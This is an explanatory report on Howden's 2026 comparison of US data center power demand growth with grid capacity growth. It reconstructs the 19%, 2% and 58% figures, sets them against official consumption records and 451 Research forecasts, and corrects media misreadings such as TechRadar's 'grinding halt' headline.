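# Howden's November 2026 finding that US data center power demand is growing ten times faster than the grid

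## What Howden reported and the basics of data center power

In November 2026, several news outlets reported on an analysis by the insurance broker Howden of data centers and the power grid in the United States. Data centers house the computers that run online services and artificial intelligence. Howden found that their power use has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by about 2% a year. By 2025, data centers used about 5% of that capacity, Arshad (2026) reported in the Fortune article *A 'mismatch in timing'*.

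Howden, a London-based group, advises companies on insurance and arranges their cover, usually for a commission or a fee. Its web page *Data centre insurance* advertises policies with limits of up to $5 billion, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. According to *Энергопотребление ЦОД в США растёт в 10 раз быстрее, чем мощности электросетей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, Howden based its growth rates on data from the US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, and S&P Global, a financial data company.

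### The September report and the November figures

The first coverage of Howden's report *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*, on September 15, 2026, was about storms and war. Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, described in the trade publication Insurance Business how Howden matched a map of working US data centers against federal records of severe weather. Tornadoes and hailstorms had struck sites in 155 locations over ten years, but 20 of those locations accounted for around 80% of the floor space hit. The war findings concerned Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 on Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. On the same day, Willard (2026), in *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*, reported for Artemis, a site that covers catastrophe bonds, Howden's view that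 capital market investors could take on some of the disaster risk.

Power entered the September story as a reason for building in dangerous places. Stuart Adam, head of natural resources at Howden US, said that developers often choose storm-exposed sites because they offer access to power and space. (The figure that Rosanes set beside this remark, that 64% of the US capacity under construction in 2026 lies outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, came from the insurer FM and not from Howden.)

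The growth comparison surfaced eight weeks later, when The Register, a British technology site, reported it on November 11. ServerNews retold The Register's story on November 12. The same day, *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026) covered the comparison for Insurance Business, and TechRadar ran its own article. Fortune followed on November 22, linking to Lisay's article as its source for the Howden analysis. Because ServerNews and Fortune drew on other coverage, the five accounts are not all independent readings of Howden's work. They agree where they overlap. Lisay wrote that power constraints add as much as 72 months to the time it takes to build a data center, and ServerNews gave a delay of two to six years for the largest projects.

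The November analysis may belong to the September report, but the best evidence is only that Insurance Business filed Lisay's article under the keyword "Howden data center supercycle report". That makes a wholly separate release the least likely explanation. The eight-week gap would fit well with either a later instalment of the same project or late attention to a chapter that Howden had already published in September. The power figures attributed to Howden here come from press accounts, not Howden's own text, so any details of method that the journalists left out are unknown.

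Some coverage also misstated the finding. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* warned in its headline that the problem "could bring the AI boom to a grinding halt by 2030", and opened by saying that current demand was ten times current capacity. Howden's tenfold gap is between the growth rates of data center demand and the grid. Current demand is far below capacity if data centers use about 5% of what the grid's plants can produce.

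The phrase "mismatch in timing" comes from Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, though a reader could easily take it for Howden's because Fortune's headline put it directly before the 19% and 2% growth rates. Gramlich used it in an interview with Fortune in September, two months before the magazine wrote about Howden's power figures, to describe the gap between how quickly data centers need power and how quickly the grid can expand. Fortune's article on Howden's figures also includes a forecast of project delays from Kathryn Burke of Marsh, a rival of Howden's, and a projection of electricity use from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, neither of which is a Howden finding.

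### Power and energy

A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site. One that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) when everything is running illustrates most of the terms in this debate. A campus of that size is large but no longer extraordinary. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield note in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that AI companies are planning sites of up to 5 GW.

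A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. It is a unit of power, the rate at which the campus uses electricity. Energy is the total amount it uses over time. If the campus runs at 1 GW for 1,000 hours, it uses one terawatt-hour (TWh). If it ran at that rate for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 8.76 TWh, about as much as 800,000 average American homes. Real campuses use less, because some machines are idle or under repair at any time and cooling takes less electricity in cold weather. The wires and transformers that serve the campus must still be able to carry the full gigawatt, since the owner may want all of it at once.

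Howden's 5% for 2025 is a share of capacity, meaning the power data centers demand divided by the most that the grid's plants could produce at once. Arshad followed it with the Lawrence Berkeley projection that data centers could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018. Those percentages are shares of energy, so the 5% for 2025 and the 12% for 2028 don't form a trend.

The two shares can differ widely even in the same year, because a data center can run more steadily than power plants do. If the 1 GW campus is on a small grid whose plants can produce 20 GW in total, its capacity share is 5%. But power plants spend much of the year idle or running below their limit, and across the United States their average output is roughly 40% of the maximum. At that rate, the small grid produces about 70 TWh a year. The campus, running at full power all year, uses 8.76 TWh, or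 12.5% of that.

### Rated capacity and what is available at the peak

Each power plant has a rated capacity, the most it can produce under standard conditions. Howden compared data center demand with grid capacity, which normally means the total rated capacity of all plants on the public grid. This total overstates what the grid can deliver when it is under strain.

If a developer builds a 1 GW solar farm to match the 1 GW campus, the farm will reach its rating only around midday in clear weather. It will produce nothing on a winter evening, when many households turn up their heating. A typical US solar farm averages about a quarter of its rating over a year, so this one would produce about 2.2 TWh annually. Four such farms would produce as much energy in a year as the campus uses, but the campus would still need batteries or another supply after sunset.

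Plants that burn fuel are more dependable but also fall short of their ratings. Gas turbines lose output in hot weather, any plant can break down, and the gas supply can fail in a hard freeze. Grid planners therefore count only the part of each plant's rating that they expect to be available when the grid is under the most strain. If a solar farm replaces a coal plant of the same rating, the grid's rated capacity stays the same, but less power is available in the evening.

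Because planners build for the few hours of highest demand, most grids have plants that sit idle for the rest of the year. A campus that can cut its draw during those hours, by pausing some computing or switching to its own generators, strains the grid much less than one that draws its full gigawatt at all times. This is the idea behind a flexible connection, in which a data center agrees to such cuts in exchange for being connected sooner.

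### Plants, lines and substations

Transformers at a power plant raise the voltage of its electricity, because less energy is lost over distance at high voltage. Transmission lines then carry the electricity over long distances to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage, and local distribution lines take it to homes and shops. A 1 GW data center campus draws far too much power for local lines, so it connects directly to the transmission network, usually through a new substation built for it.

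Any of these parts can hold up a project. A region may have spare generating capacity but no room on the lines between the plants and the campus. Or the lines may be adequate, but the transformers for the substation may not have arrived. Operators also have to keep capacity in reserve in case the network suddenly loses a major line or a large plant, so a line that looks half empty may have little room for a new customer. Gramlich told Fortune that the pace is slow because thousands of interconnected parts must work together, which takes "deliberate study and planning".

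For the same reason, a national total has limited use. The contiguous United States has one grid in the East, one in the West and one covering most of Texas, and the links between them can carry little power. Spare capacity in Oregon doesn't help a campus in Virginia. Howden's 2% is for all the plants combined, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular site will get its gigawatt.

### Sites with and without a grid link

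Developers who cannot get a grid connection in time increasingly generate their own power at or beside the data center. The industry calls this on-site or behind-the-meter power because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter, which measures what a customer takes from the grid. Nearly every data center also has batteries and diesel generators, but these are for emergencies and run for hours at a time.

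A data center with on-site power can still use the grid. The 1 GW campus might run on 600 megawatts (MW) of its own gas turbines and take the other 400 MW from the utility. If a turbine fails, the campus can draw more from the grid, provided its contract and the lines allow it. It might also start on turbines alone and connect years later. S&P Global (2026) describes on-site generation as this kind of bridge to a grid connection. It was tracking 134 projects that plan to put a power supply next to a data center, and it expected such sources, mostly gas, to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. It also found that the largest cloud companies ultimately prefer grid power for its reliability and cost. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that developers intend many on-site gas plants to be temporary, but warns that it may make financial sense to keep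 them running once they are built.

A campus with no grid connection is harder to engineer. Ten 100 MW turbines can just meet a 1 GW load, but if one is down for maintenance and another breaks, the campus is left with 800 MW and must shut off a fifth of that load. To be safe, it needs perhaps twelve turbines, and it pays for two that mostly stand idle. On the public grid, hundreds of plants share that reserve and all customers share its cost. The isolated campus must also match every jump in its computing load with its own equipment, and it has nowhere to send surplus electricity when the load drops.

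Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks* reports the view of another broker, Brown & Brown, that at an ordinary grid-connected site the utility bears the risks of generating and distributing power, while the operator is responsible for the building and its uptime. An operator that generates its own power also takes on some of the utility's risks, and ServerNews reports that Howden made a similar point.

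These distinctions affect how to read Howden's scenario for 2030, in which data centers hold their capacity share at 5% by getting up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from sources other than the grid. Fortune described that power as coming from "off the grid", which suggests campuses with no grid connection. ServerNews described it as generation behind the meter, in which case most of the sites could still be connected to the grid, and many could be using their own plants only until they get a larger grid connection.

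## How the 19% and 2% growth figures compare

Howden's two percentages are average annual growth rates. Such a rate is the constant yearly percentage that would turn a starting value into a final value, with each year's growth compounding on the last. For a quantity that goes from A to B over n years, the formula is:

growth rate = (B ÷ A)^(1/n) − 1

If a region's data centers drew 2 GW in 2020 and 4 GW in 2025, their demand doubled in five years. The fifth root of 2 is about 1.149, so the growth rate is about 14.9% a year. The formula uses only the first and last values, so the rate is the same whether demand grew steadily or stayed flat for four years and doubled in the fifth.

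If both of Howden's rates are right, data centers drew about 77 times as much power in 2025 as in 2000 (1.19²⁵), while the grid grew by 64% (1.02²⁵). A quantity growing 19% a year doubles about every four years, compared with every 35 years at 2%.

"Ten times faster" is 19 divided by 2, or 9.5, rounded up. The ratio is imprecise because the 2% figure is small and already rounded. If the grid grew by 1.5% a year, the ratio would be nearly 13, and if it grew by 2.5%, the ratio would be below 8. The ratio also reflects how small data centers were at the start. Howden's growth rates and its 5% figure for 2025 imply that data centers took only about 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000, and demand that small can grow very fast for years before it affects power plant planning.

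TechRadar mistook this ratio of growth rates for a ratio of sizes, which put it off by a factor of 200. Data center demand is 5% of grid capacity, so capacity is 20 times demand, rather than the tenth of demand that TechRadar's reading implies. If both of Howden's growth rates continued unchanged, data center demand would not equal grid capacity until about 2044, or reach ten times that capacity until about 2059, and growth of 19% a year could hardly last that long.

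### What data centers and the grid add each year

The amounts added each year give a better sense of the strain than growth rates do. Suppose grid capacity in 2025 is 100 units, which makes data center demand 5 units. A 19% rise adds 0.95 units of demand in 2026, and a 2% rise adds 2 units of capacity. Data center demand therefore increases by less than half as much as grid capacity, even though its growth rate is almost ten times higher.

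That changes if the rates hold, because 19% applies to a larger amount each year:

| Year | Data center demand | Grid capacity | Added by data centers | Added by the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.0 | 100.0 | | |
| 2026 | 6.0 | 102.0 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| 2027 | 7.1 | 104.0 | 1.13 | 2.04 |
| 2028 | 8.4 | 106.1 | 1.35 | 2.08 |
| 2029 | 10.0 | 108.2 | 1.60 | 2.12 |
| 2030 | 11.9 | 110.4 | 1.91 | 2.16 |
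| 2031 | 14.2 | 112.6 | 2.27 | 2.21 |

The yearly additions from data centers and the grid become equal between 2030 and 2031. In year t after 2026, data centers add 0.95 × 1.19^t and the grid adds 2 × 1.02^t. These are equal when (1.19 ÷ 1.02)^t = 2 ÷ 0.95, so t is about 4.8.

At that point data centers would use only about 12% of grid capacity, but their growth would take up all the capacity the grid added, leaving none for new factories, electric cars or population growth. This problem is more serious than the ratio of 10 alone suggests, and it is several years away. The calculation also overstates what the grid can supply, because it assumes all rated capacity is available whenever a data center needs it.

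### What Howden probably measured

The press accounts do not make clear whether the 19% describes the power that data centers can draw or the energy they consume. Arshad wrote of "power to data centers" in one sentence and of "data center power use" in the next. ServerNews named S&P Global as one of Howden's two data sources, and the data most likely came from 451 Research, the S&P unit that tracks the data center industry. Howden had used 451 Research data in September to estimate that data centers in the 20 most storm-struck locations earn roughly $16 billion a year, according to Rosanes.

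Howden's figures also match 451 Research's in size. According to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), 451 Research put the grid power supplied to US data centers at about 64.4 GW in 2025. If that is 5% of grid capacity, total capacity is about 1,290 GW, which is close to the Energy Information Administration's total for the country's power plants. In Howden's 2030 scenario, 110 GW is 58% of data center power, which implies a total of about 190 GW, close to 451 Research's forecast of 183.2 GW. This evidence is circumstantial, but it strongly suggests that Howden used 451 Research's figures.

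The 451 Research figure measures power, in gigawatts, and appears to be closer to data centers' peak draw than to their average. If US sites drew 64.4 GW continuously, they would use 564 TWh in a year. The company's low-end estimate for all of North America in 2025, also published by S&P Global, is just over 386 TWh.

These estimates change considerably between editions. In June 2025, Hering and Dlin (2025) reported 451 Research's estimate that data centers had used 47.4 GW of grid power in 2024 and would use about 58 GW in 2025. By September, its 2025 estimate was 61.8 GW, according to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025). The final estimate of 64.4 GW was reported as 25% growth, which implies about 51.5 GW for 2024, so the analysts had also raised their 2024 estimate. By these final figures, data centers added nearly 13 GW in 2025, while 2% growth in a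 1,290 GW grid would be about 26 GW, so the comparison in units above also holds in gigawatts.

451 Research expected demand to rise in 2026 by 27.7% in Virginia, to 16.6 GW, and by 35.9% in Texas, to 13.5 GW. It expected demand to grow by more than 50% in both Ohio and Iowa and to more than double in Indiana, though only to 1.6 GW. Virginia and Texas together accounted for over a third of the national total in 2025. The national capacity share of 5% averages places where data centers are already among the grid's main customers with others where they use very little of its power.

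### The official record of consumption

Government-funded studies of data centers go back to 2000 and measure energy, in terawatt-hours. They show much slower growth than 19% a year.

The 2000 figure has to be worked out from later ones. A Department of Energy fact sheet put data center consumption at 61 TWh in 2006, double the 2000 level, which implies about 30 TWh in 2000. Berkeley Lab (2016), the laboratory whose projection Fortune quoted, estimated 70 TWh for 2014. It found that consumption had risen 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and about 4% from 2010 to 2014. Dividing 70 by 1.04, 1.24 and 1.90 gives 28.6 TWh for 2000, close to the figure implied by the fact sheet.

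For the end of the period, Berkeley Lab (2025) reported 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028* gives the growth rates from the same study as about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. The whole record looks like this:

| Period | Total growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 90% | 13.7% |
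| 2005–2010 | 24% | 4.4% |
| 2010–2014 | 4% | 1.0% |
| 2014–2018 | about 31% | about 7% |
| 2018–2023 | about 129% | about 18% |

Growth from 28.6 TWh to 176 TWh in 23 years averages about 8% a year. Chaining together the growth rates in the table gives about 9% instead, because the later Berkeley Lab study lowered the estimate for 2014 from 70 TWh to 58 TWh. Both rates from the official record are less than half of Howden's 19%.

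Average growth stays well below 19% a year when the period is extended to 2025. Berkeley Lab projected growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023 to 2028, which would put 2025 consumption between 225 and 284 TWh. Average annual growth since 2000 would then be 9% to 10%. Data center consumption would have grown by a factor of eight to ten in 25 years, compared with a factor of 77 at 19% a year.

The long-run average is so low mainly because demand barely grew in the years after 2010. People were using far more online services, but data centers had become more efficient. Berkeley Lab's researchers credited better cooling, among other things. Many operators had previously chilled entire rooms whether or not the machines needed it. Server sales had also slowed in 2009, probably because of the recession. Demand then began to grow again, and the lab attributes most of the increase since 2017 to AI servers.

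This history also shows the risk of extending a growth rate into the future. In its fact sheet, the Department of Energy expected the 12% annual growth of the early 2000s to continue, which would have meant about 150 TWh in 2014, more than double what data centers actually used. Berkeley Lab underestimated growth in 2016, projecting a total increase of only 4% from 2014 to 2020. According to its later figures, consumption had already risen by about 31% by 2018.

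### Why Howden's rate is so much higher

One possible explanation is that Howden measured capacity and the government studies measured consumption. Smith (2025), a co-author of the Berkeley Lab study, cautions in her slides, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, that "unit conversions can be tricky" because her team counts electricity consumed while the industry tends to talk about the rated capacity of its buildings. That capacity includes power for machines that are idle or not yet installed. Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh for 2023 is an average draw of 20 GW, less than half of the 47.4 GW that 451 Research first estimated for the following year.

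But the difference in units can't explain the difference in growth. If data centers drew about 64 GW in 2025 after growing 77-fold, they drew about 0.8 GW in 2000. The official estimates for 2000 work out to an average of more than 3 GW. Capacity is usually higher than average use and can't be lower, so Howden's starting point must leave out most of the data centers that existed at the time.

The 451 Research figures would overstate growth since 2000. They cover leased data centers, cryptocurrency mines and hyperscale sites, which are the very large ones run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hering and Dlin explain that the forecast for 2030 excludes data centers that belong to other kinds of companies. In 2000 those were most of the industry. Banks, insurers, universities and government offices kept their servers in their own buildings, and there was no cloud industry yet.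 A count that excludes these data centers therefore starts close to zero. When a bank later closes its server room and rents computing from Amazon, the count goes up, even if the bank's total power use stays the same or falls.

Cryptocurrency mining also raises the growth rate. The first cryptocurrency, Bitcoin, launched in 2009, so mining adds nothing to the 2000 figure and a good deal to the 2025 figure. Hering and Dlin reported that mining was the main source of data center demand for grid power in Texas, then the largest state market by 451 Research's count.

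Howden might also have taken a simple average of the yearly percentage changes, which is higher than the compound rate when growth is uneven. For example, a quantity that doubles in one year and stays flat in the next has grown by 50% a year on a simple average and by 41% compounded. But the simple average of the growth rates in the official record is still only about 9%. The narrower coverage is by far the better explanation, though only Howden could confirm it.

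Howden's 19% average over 25 years is probably a fair growth rate for modern commercial data centers but a poor one for all American data centers since 2000. It overstates growth in the earlier years and, if anything, slightly understates recent growth. According to official figures, consumption grew by 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, and S&P Global's report that grid power to data centers nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025 implies growth of close to 25% a year.

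### The grid's 2%

Howden's 2% figure for grid growth is sound. According to Energy Information Administration data, the capacity of US power plants grew from about 812 GW in 2000 to 1,189 GW at the end of 2023, an average of 1.7% a year. Developers then added about 49 GW in 2024 and 53 GW in 2025, the most in any year since 2002, while relatively few plants closed. Including those two years raises the average to about 1.8%, which rounds to 2%.

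Power companies build plants when they expect customers for them, and for most of this period they did not expect many, so the 2% doesn't show how fast the grid could grow. Bean (2026) notes in *Growing the U.S. Electricity System*, a University of Houston white paper, that annual US electricity demand rose by only 10% in 20 years, or less than 0.5% a year. Factories and households did more with electricity but used it more efficiently. At Howden's 2% a year, the grid's capacity would have grown by almost half over the same 20 years, outpacing demand at least on paper.

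Bean's figure also shows how much the "ten times" depends on the comparison. Data center consumption, growing at 8% a year, is growing at least 16 times as fast as all electricity consumption and about 4 times as fast as grid capacity. Both ratios are defensible uses of official data. The first shows how far data centers have diverged from other customers, while the second is closer to Howden's question of whether the grid is keeping up.

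Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies told Fortune that after about 25 years of slow growth, utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Even so, recent additions are well above the long-run average. Developers added 53 GW in 2025, about 4% of existing capacity before subtracting closures. Early in 2026, they told the Energy Information Administration that they planned to add another 86 GW that year. That would be a record, although some planned projects always slip into the following year or disappear.

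At the newer rates of 25% a year for data centers and 4% for the grid, data centers would add 1.25 units in 2026 and the grid would add 4. The yearly additions would become equal in about 2032, one or two years later than with Howden's rates. The faster growth rates nearly offset each other, so using them instead of the historical averages changes the timing only slightly.

### What the new plants deliver at the peak

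Most of the recent additions are solar farms and batteries, which weakens the comparison between data center demand and rated capacity. PJM, which runs the largest US power market and serves Virginia's data centers, rates each kind of plant by how much it can be counted on when supplies are shortest. In its recent auctions, PJM has credited solar panels that track the sun with a little over a tenth of their rated capacity. Batteries that can run for four hours get somewhat more than half, efficient gas plants get about three quarters, and nuclear plants get 95%.

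Solar gets so little credit because PJM's worst hours now tend to come on cold winter mornings and evenings. A battery can discharge at full power then, but it runs out after a few hours and needs surplus power to recharge. Gas plants lose a quarter of their rating mainly because a hard freeze can disable many of them at once.

Planners count on about 1 GW from 10 GW of new solar plants in the grid's worst hours, compared with 5 or 6 GW from the same capacity of four-hour batteries and about 7.5 GW from gas plants. Meeting the roughly 13 GW of demand that data centers added in 2025 would therefore take about 17 GW of new gas plants or more than 100 GW of solar farms without storage. No one would rely on solar alone for this, but the comparison shows that total rated capacity is a poor guide to the supply available to a customer that runs all night.

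Solar power can still be useful to data centers. Its ratings depend on the region and change with the mix of plants. In hot places where demand peaks on summer afternoons, solar farms produce when the grid needs them, although each new farm helps less as the hours of tightest supply move toward sunset. Bean cites recent work in which very large solar farms with batteries, in good locations, could meet 97% of a constant demand over the year at a cost approaching $100 per megawatt-hour. That takes far more panels than comparing ratings would suggest, plus another source for the remaining 3%.

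S&P Global found that additions of gas capacity reached a low in 2024, even as orders for large turbines reached a 20-year high of 14 GW. Much of that equipment will start producing power only in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Rated capacity has therefore grown fast by historical standards since 2023, but the supply available in the hours that planners worry about has grown much less.

In the meantime, the grid can supply more energy without more plants, since many existing ones sit idle for much of the year. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) modeled what would happen through 2030 if data centers grew faster than in its main scenario. Developers could add little extra capacity in that time, so existing gas and coal plants ran for more hours and met 55% to 85% of the additional demand. A comparison with capacity growth leaves out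 this large source of supply. It helps less in the tightest hours of the year, when most of those plants are already running.

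## Howden's 2030 calculation and the claim of a halt

Howden calculated how much off-grid power data centers would need in 2030 if they kept growing at current rates while holding their 2025 share of US grid capacity, about 5%. They would have to get up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from outside the grid, Arshad reported. Howden considers that level unlikely, so the 58% is not its forecast.

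### Reconstructing the 58%

The press accounts leave out Howden's working, but the growth rates are enough to get close to its answer. Call data center demand in 2025 D. At 19% a year, it reaches D × 1.19^n after n years. A fixed share of grid capacity grows only as fast as the grid does, so the power data centers can take from the grid reaches D × 1.02^n. The rest has to come from elsewhere:

off-grid fraction = 1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.19)^n

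Holding the share at 3% or 8% instead of 5% would give the same fraction, because the fraction depends only on the two growth rates and the number of years.

The formula gives about 54% over the five years from 2025 to 2030, and 60% over six years. Rounding in the published rates can't explain the difference from 58%, since even growth rates of 19.5% for data centers and 1.5% for the grid give only 56% after five years. Reaching 58% in five years would take demand growth of about 21% a year.

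The gap is wider in gigawatts. Howden's figures imply total demand of about 190 GW in 2030, but 451 Research's 64.4 GW for 2025 would grow to only 154 GW at 19% a year. Data centers could take 71 GW of that from the grid under the 5% cap. They would need to find the other 83 GW elsewhere, compared with 110 GW on Howden's figures.

Howden may have taken its 2030 total from 451 Research's forecast of 183.2 GW, which implies growth of about 23% a year, instead of extending the 25-year average. Subtracting 71 GW from that forecast leaves 112 GW, or 61% of the total. If the grid grows by 3.6% a year, nearer its recent pace, the result is 106 GW, or 58%. Both results are close to Howden's, so this is the most likely method, and "current growth rates" would then mean recent rates. But other combinations of inputs could produce the same figures.

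S&P Global describes the 183.2 GW in 451 Research's forecast as data centers' demand for grid power. If Howden used that forecast, it would have treated more than half of this demand as power that data centers must get elsewhere. That would be an unusual use of the number, though a legitimate way to measure a possible shortfall. It would not make the forecast a prediction that data centers will leave the grid.

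### How the result changes with the growth rates

The table below applies the formula to the five years from 2025 to 2030, with demand starting at 64.4 GW. The last column removes the cap and shows the share of grid capacity that data centers would use if they took all their power from the grid.

| Demand growth per year | Grid growth per year | Off-grid fraction in 2030 | Off-grid power | Capacity share with no cap |
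|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 37% | 42 GW | 8.0% |
| 12% | 3% | 34% | 39 GW | 7.6% |
| 19% | 2% | 54% | 83 GW | 10.8% |
| 19% | 3% | 51% | 79 GW | 10.3% |
| 25% | 2% | 64% | 125 GW | 13.8% |
| 25% | 3% | 62% | 122 GW | 13.2% |

Raising grid growth from 2% to 3% a year lowers the off-grid fraction by only two or three percentage points, because the cap limits data centers to a twentieth of whatever the grid adds. To hold their share at 5% without off-grid power, the whole grid would have to grow as fast as they do, at 19% a year, which would mean more than doubling the country's power plant fleet by 2030.

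Demand growth matters far more and is the less certain of the two rates. The off-grid requirement triples between the 12% and 25% rows, and even forecasts from a single company disagree on where in that range growth will fall. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives a 451 Research base forecast in which energy consumption rises from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030. This growth of about 15% a year would put the off-grid fraction at 45%.

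Revisions to the forecast in gigawatts have an even larger effect. In June 2025, 451 Research expected data centers to need 58 GW from the grid by the end of that year and 117.1 GW by 2030. With those figures, the same calculation leaves 53 GW to come from outside the grid. The April 2026 edition, which has a higher starting point and forecasts 183.2 GW for 2030, leaves 112 GW. The supposed shortfall more than doubled in ten months, although the calculation still assumed 2% grid growth.

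### Why the share need not stay at 5%

The off-grid requirement comes from holding data centers' share of grid capacity fixed, and the growth rates affect its size. If data centers instead took all their growth from the grid, they would use about 11% of its capacity in 2030 at Howden's rates, and the off-grid requirement would be zero.

The share was 5% in 2025 and had been rising quickly, and no rule or engineering limit keeps it at that level. S&P Global found that grid power to data centers nearly tripled after 2020, which implies a share of roughly 2% in 2020. In the scenario, the share stays flat through 2030 after more than doubling in the previous five years.

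A grid of 1,290 GW growing at 2% a year adds about 134 GW by 2030. The cap would let data centers use less than 7 GW of that, about as much as they added in six months of 2025. The other 127 GW would be for everyone else, even though total US electricity demand had grown by less than 0.5% a year for two decades. At 19% growth, data centers would need 89 GW more in 2030 than in 2025, which is less than the grid would add.

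A cap looks more reasonable when judged by the hours when supply is tightest. If half of those 134 GW were solar farms and half were four-hour batteries, planners could rely on about 44 GW by PJM's ratings, half of what data centers would want. This is a rough illustration, since the ratings differ between regions and developers will also build gas plants. But a utility that has to keep homes heated on a January morning can't promise power to a new campus based on the full rated capacity of solar farms and batteries.

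PJM faced this problem in May 2026, when it received emergency permission from the US Energy Department to cut power to data centers because of unusually hot weather, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. S&P Global warns of possible local shortfalls in generation, or difficulty building transmission lines, in both PJM's territory and Texas, which include several of the places where developers most want to build. Spare capacity elsewhere in the country is little use to them there. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) puts the wait for a new connection at up to seven years, so some developers who applied in 2026 would get no power from the grid before 2033.

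All of this could keep the share from rising as fast as data center owners would like, but it doesn't explain why the share should stop at 5%, and some of the same evidence suggests it can go higher. PJM's emergency permission covered data centers that already had grid connections. Cutting their power for a few hours lets a grid operator connect more data centers than the grid can supply at every moment, which would allow a higher share over the rest of the year.

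S&P Global analysts expect grid power to limit the expansion of large customers for the first time in decades, but they also find that US grids have significant spare generating capacity for most of the year. Flexible connections are meant to open up that spare capacity. The consulting firm BCG argues that data centers could come online years sooner by accepting power cuts when the grid is strained, shifting some of their computing to other hours and using their own generators or batteries. BloombergNEF also finds that such connections can be faster. It is less clear how much computing owners will agree to interrupt, since idle AI chips are expensive.

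The grid also did not look close to a general breakdown in the summer of 2026. Larson (2026) reported in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors grid reliability, found no region at high risk that season. Analysts called this a reprieve because they expect the pressure from data centers to return by 2030.

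At least one forecast implies the share will rise substantially. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expects the capacity of grid-connected data centers to nearly quadruple in four years, even after allowing for canceled projects, according to Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*. Howden's cap would allow only 8% growth in that time. Wood Mackenzie's forecast may be too high, but to hold growth to 8%, utilities would have to turn away nearly every large project now waiting for a connection. The 5% share is a useful baseline for measuring how fast data centers are outgrowing the grid, but a poor estimate of how much grid power they will get.

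### Why 110 GW off the grid is unlikely

Howden has good reason to doubt its own scenario, although developers have proposed enough projects. Rabobank counts more than 130 GW of proposed on-site power across the United States, which seems to leave a margin over 110 GW.

Spare equipment uses up most of the margin. If off-grid campuses install twelve turbines for every ten they need, supplying 110 GW takes 132 GW of generators, so developers would have to finish almost every proposed project by 2030. Sites that stay connected to the grid need fewer spares, but developers cancel or postpone many plans of this kind.

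On-site power is also expensive. S&P Global puts its full cost, including spare equipment, at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. The cost has risen 30% to 50% in two years. Developers will pay it to open a campus early, but they have little reason to keep paying once they can connect to the grid. Charley Daitch, chief executive of the data center developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure, told S&P Global that on-site gas plants are used "very infrequently when the grid is there".

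S&P Global itself expects on-site sources to meet about a quarter of new demand by 2030, much less than in Howden's scenario. Under 451 Research's forecast, that would be about 30 GW, or 16% of total demand. Howden's 58% is a share of all demand, including demand from data centers that already run on grid power. If those stayed on the grid, off-grid sources would have to supply about 88% of the growth to 190 GW under Howden's scenario.

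Howden's 110 GW off-grid requirement is also easy to confuse with Wood Mackenzie's projection that total US data center capacity, on and off the grid, may reach 110 GW by 2030. Howden's figure is more than twice the 45 GW of new generation that the credit rating firm Moody's estimates the data center boom will need through 2030, as reported in The Straits Times' *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026).

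### Where the "grinding halt" came from

In its November 12 headline, TechRadar warned of "a grinding halt by 2030". The summary beneath it was slightly more careful, saying the boom would collapse by 2030 if no new power sources came online. The headline omitted that condition, though it did mention the efforts described in the summary, where AI companies were already turning to gas turbines and nuclear reactors.

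The "grinding halt" is most likely TechRadar's own wording. Its headline and summary don't attribute the halt to Howden, and the other coverage points to a different conclusion. Lisay's headline and summary for Insurance Business describe longer construction times, a move toward on-site generation and new risks to insure. Arshad called the gap one of the AI industry's biggest bottlenecks. A halt would also be an odd conclusion for Howden to draw from a scenario it considers unlikely.

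TechRadar's claim that the boom will halt without new power is close to a truism, because data centers can't keep growing without more electricity. Whether the boom halts depends on how much new power is added, and developers were building both grid and on-site power plants when the article appeared.

Howden's calculation ends in 2030, but that year has no special meaning, because the pressure it describes starts earlier. If data centers had to stay at 5% of grid capacity, they would need 14% of their power from outside the grid by the end of 2026, 27% by 2027 and 37% by 2028. A cap strict enough to stop the boom would therefore have started to limit it in the first year.

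### A halt, a slowdown or a shift to on-site power

If Howden is right to doubt the 58% and data centers get less power from outside the grid, their demand will grow more slowly, they will take a larger share of grid capacity, or both. The table below shows how fast data center demand could grow from 64.4 GW in 2025 under different grid shares and amounts of on-site power, assuming the grid grows by 2% a year.

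| Share of grid capacity in 2030 | On-site power in 2030 | Total data center power | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 71 GW | 2% |
| 5% | 30 GW | 101 GW | 9% |
| 8% | none | 114 GW | 12% |
| 8% | 30 GW | 144 GW | 17% |
| 5% | 110 GW | 181 GW | 23% |

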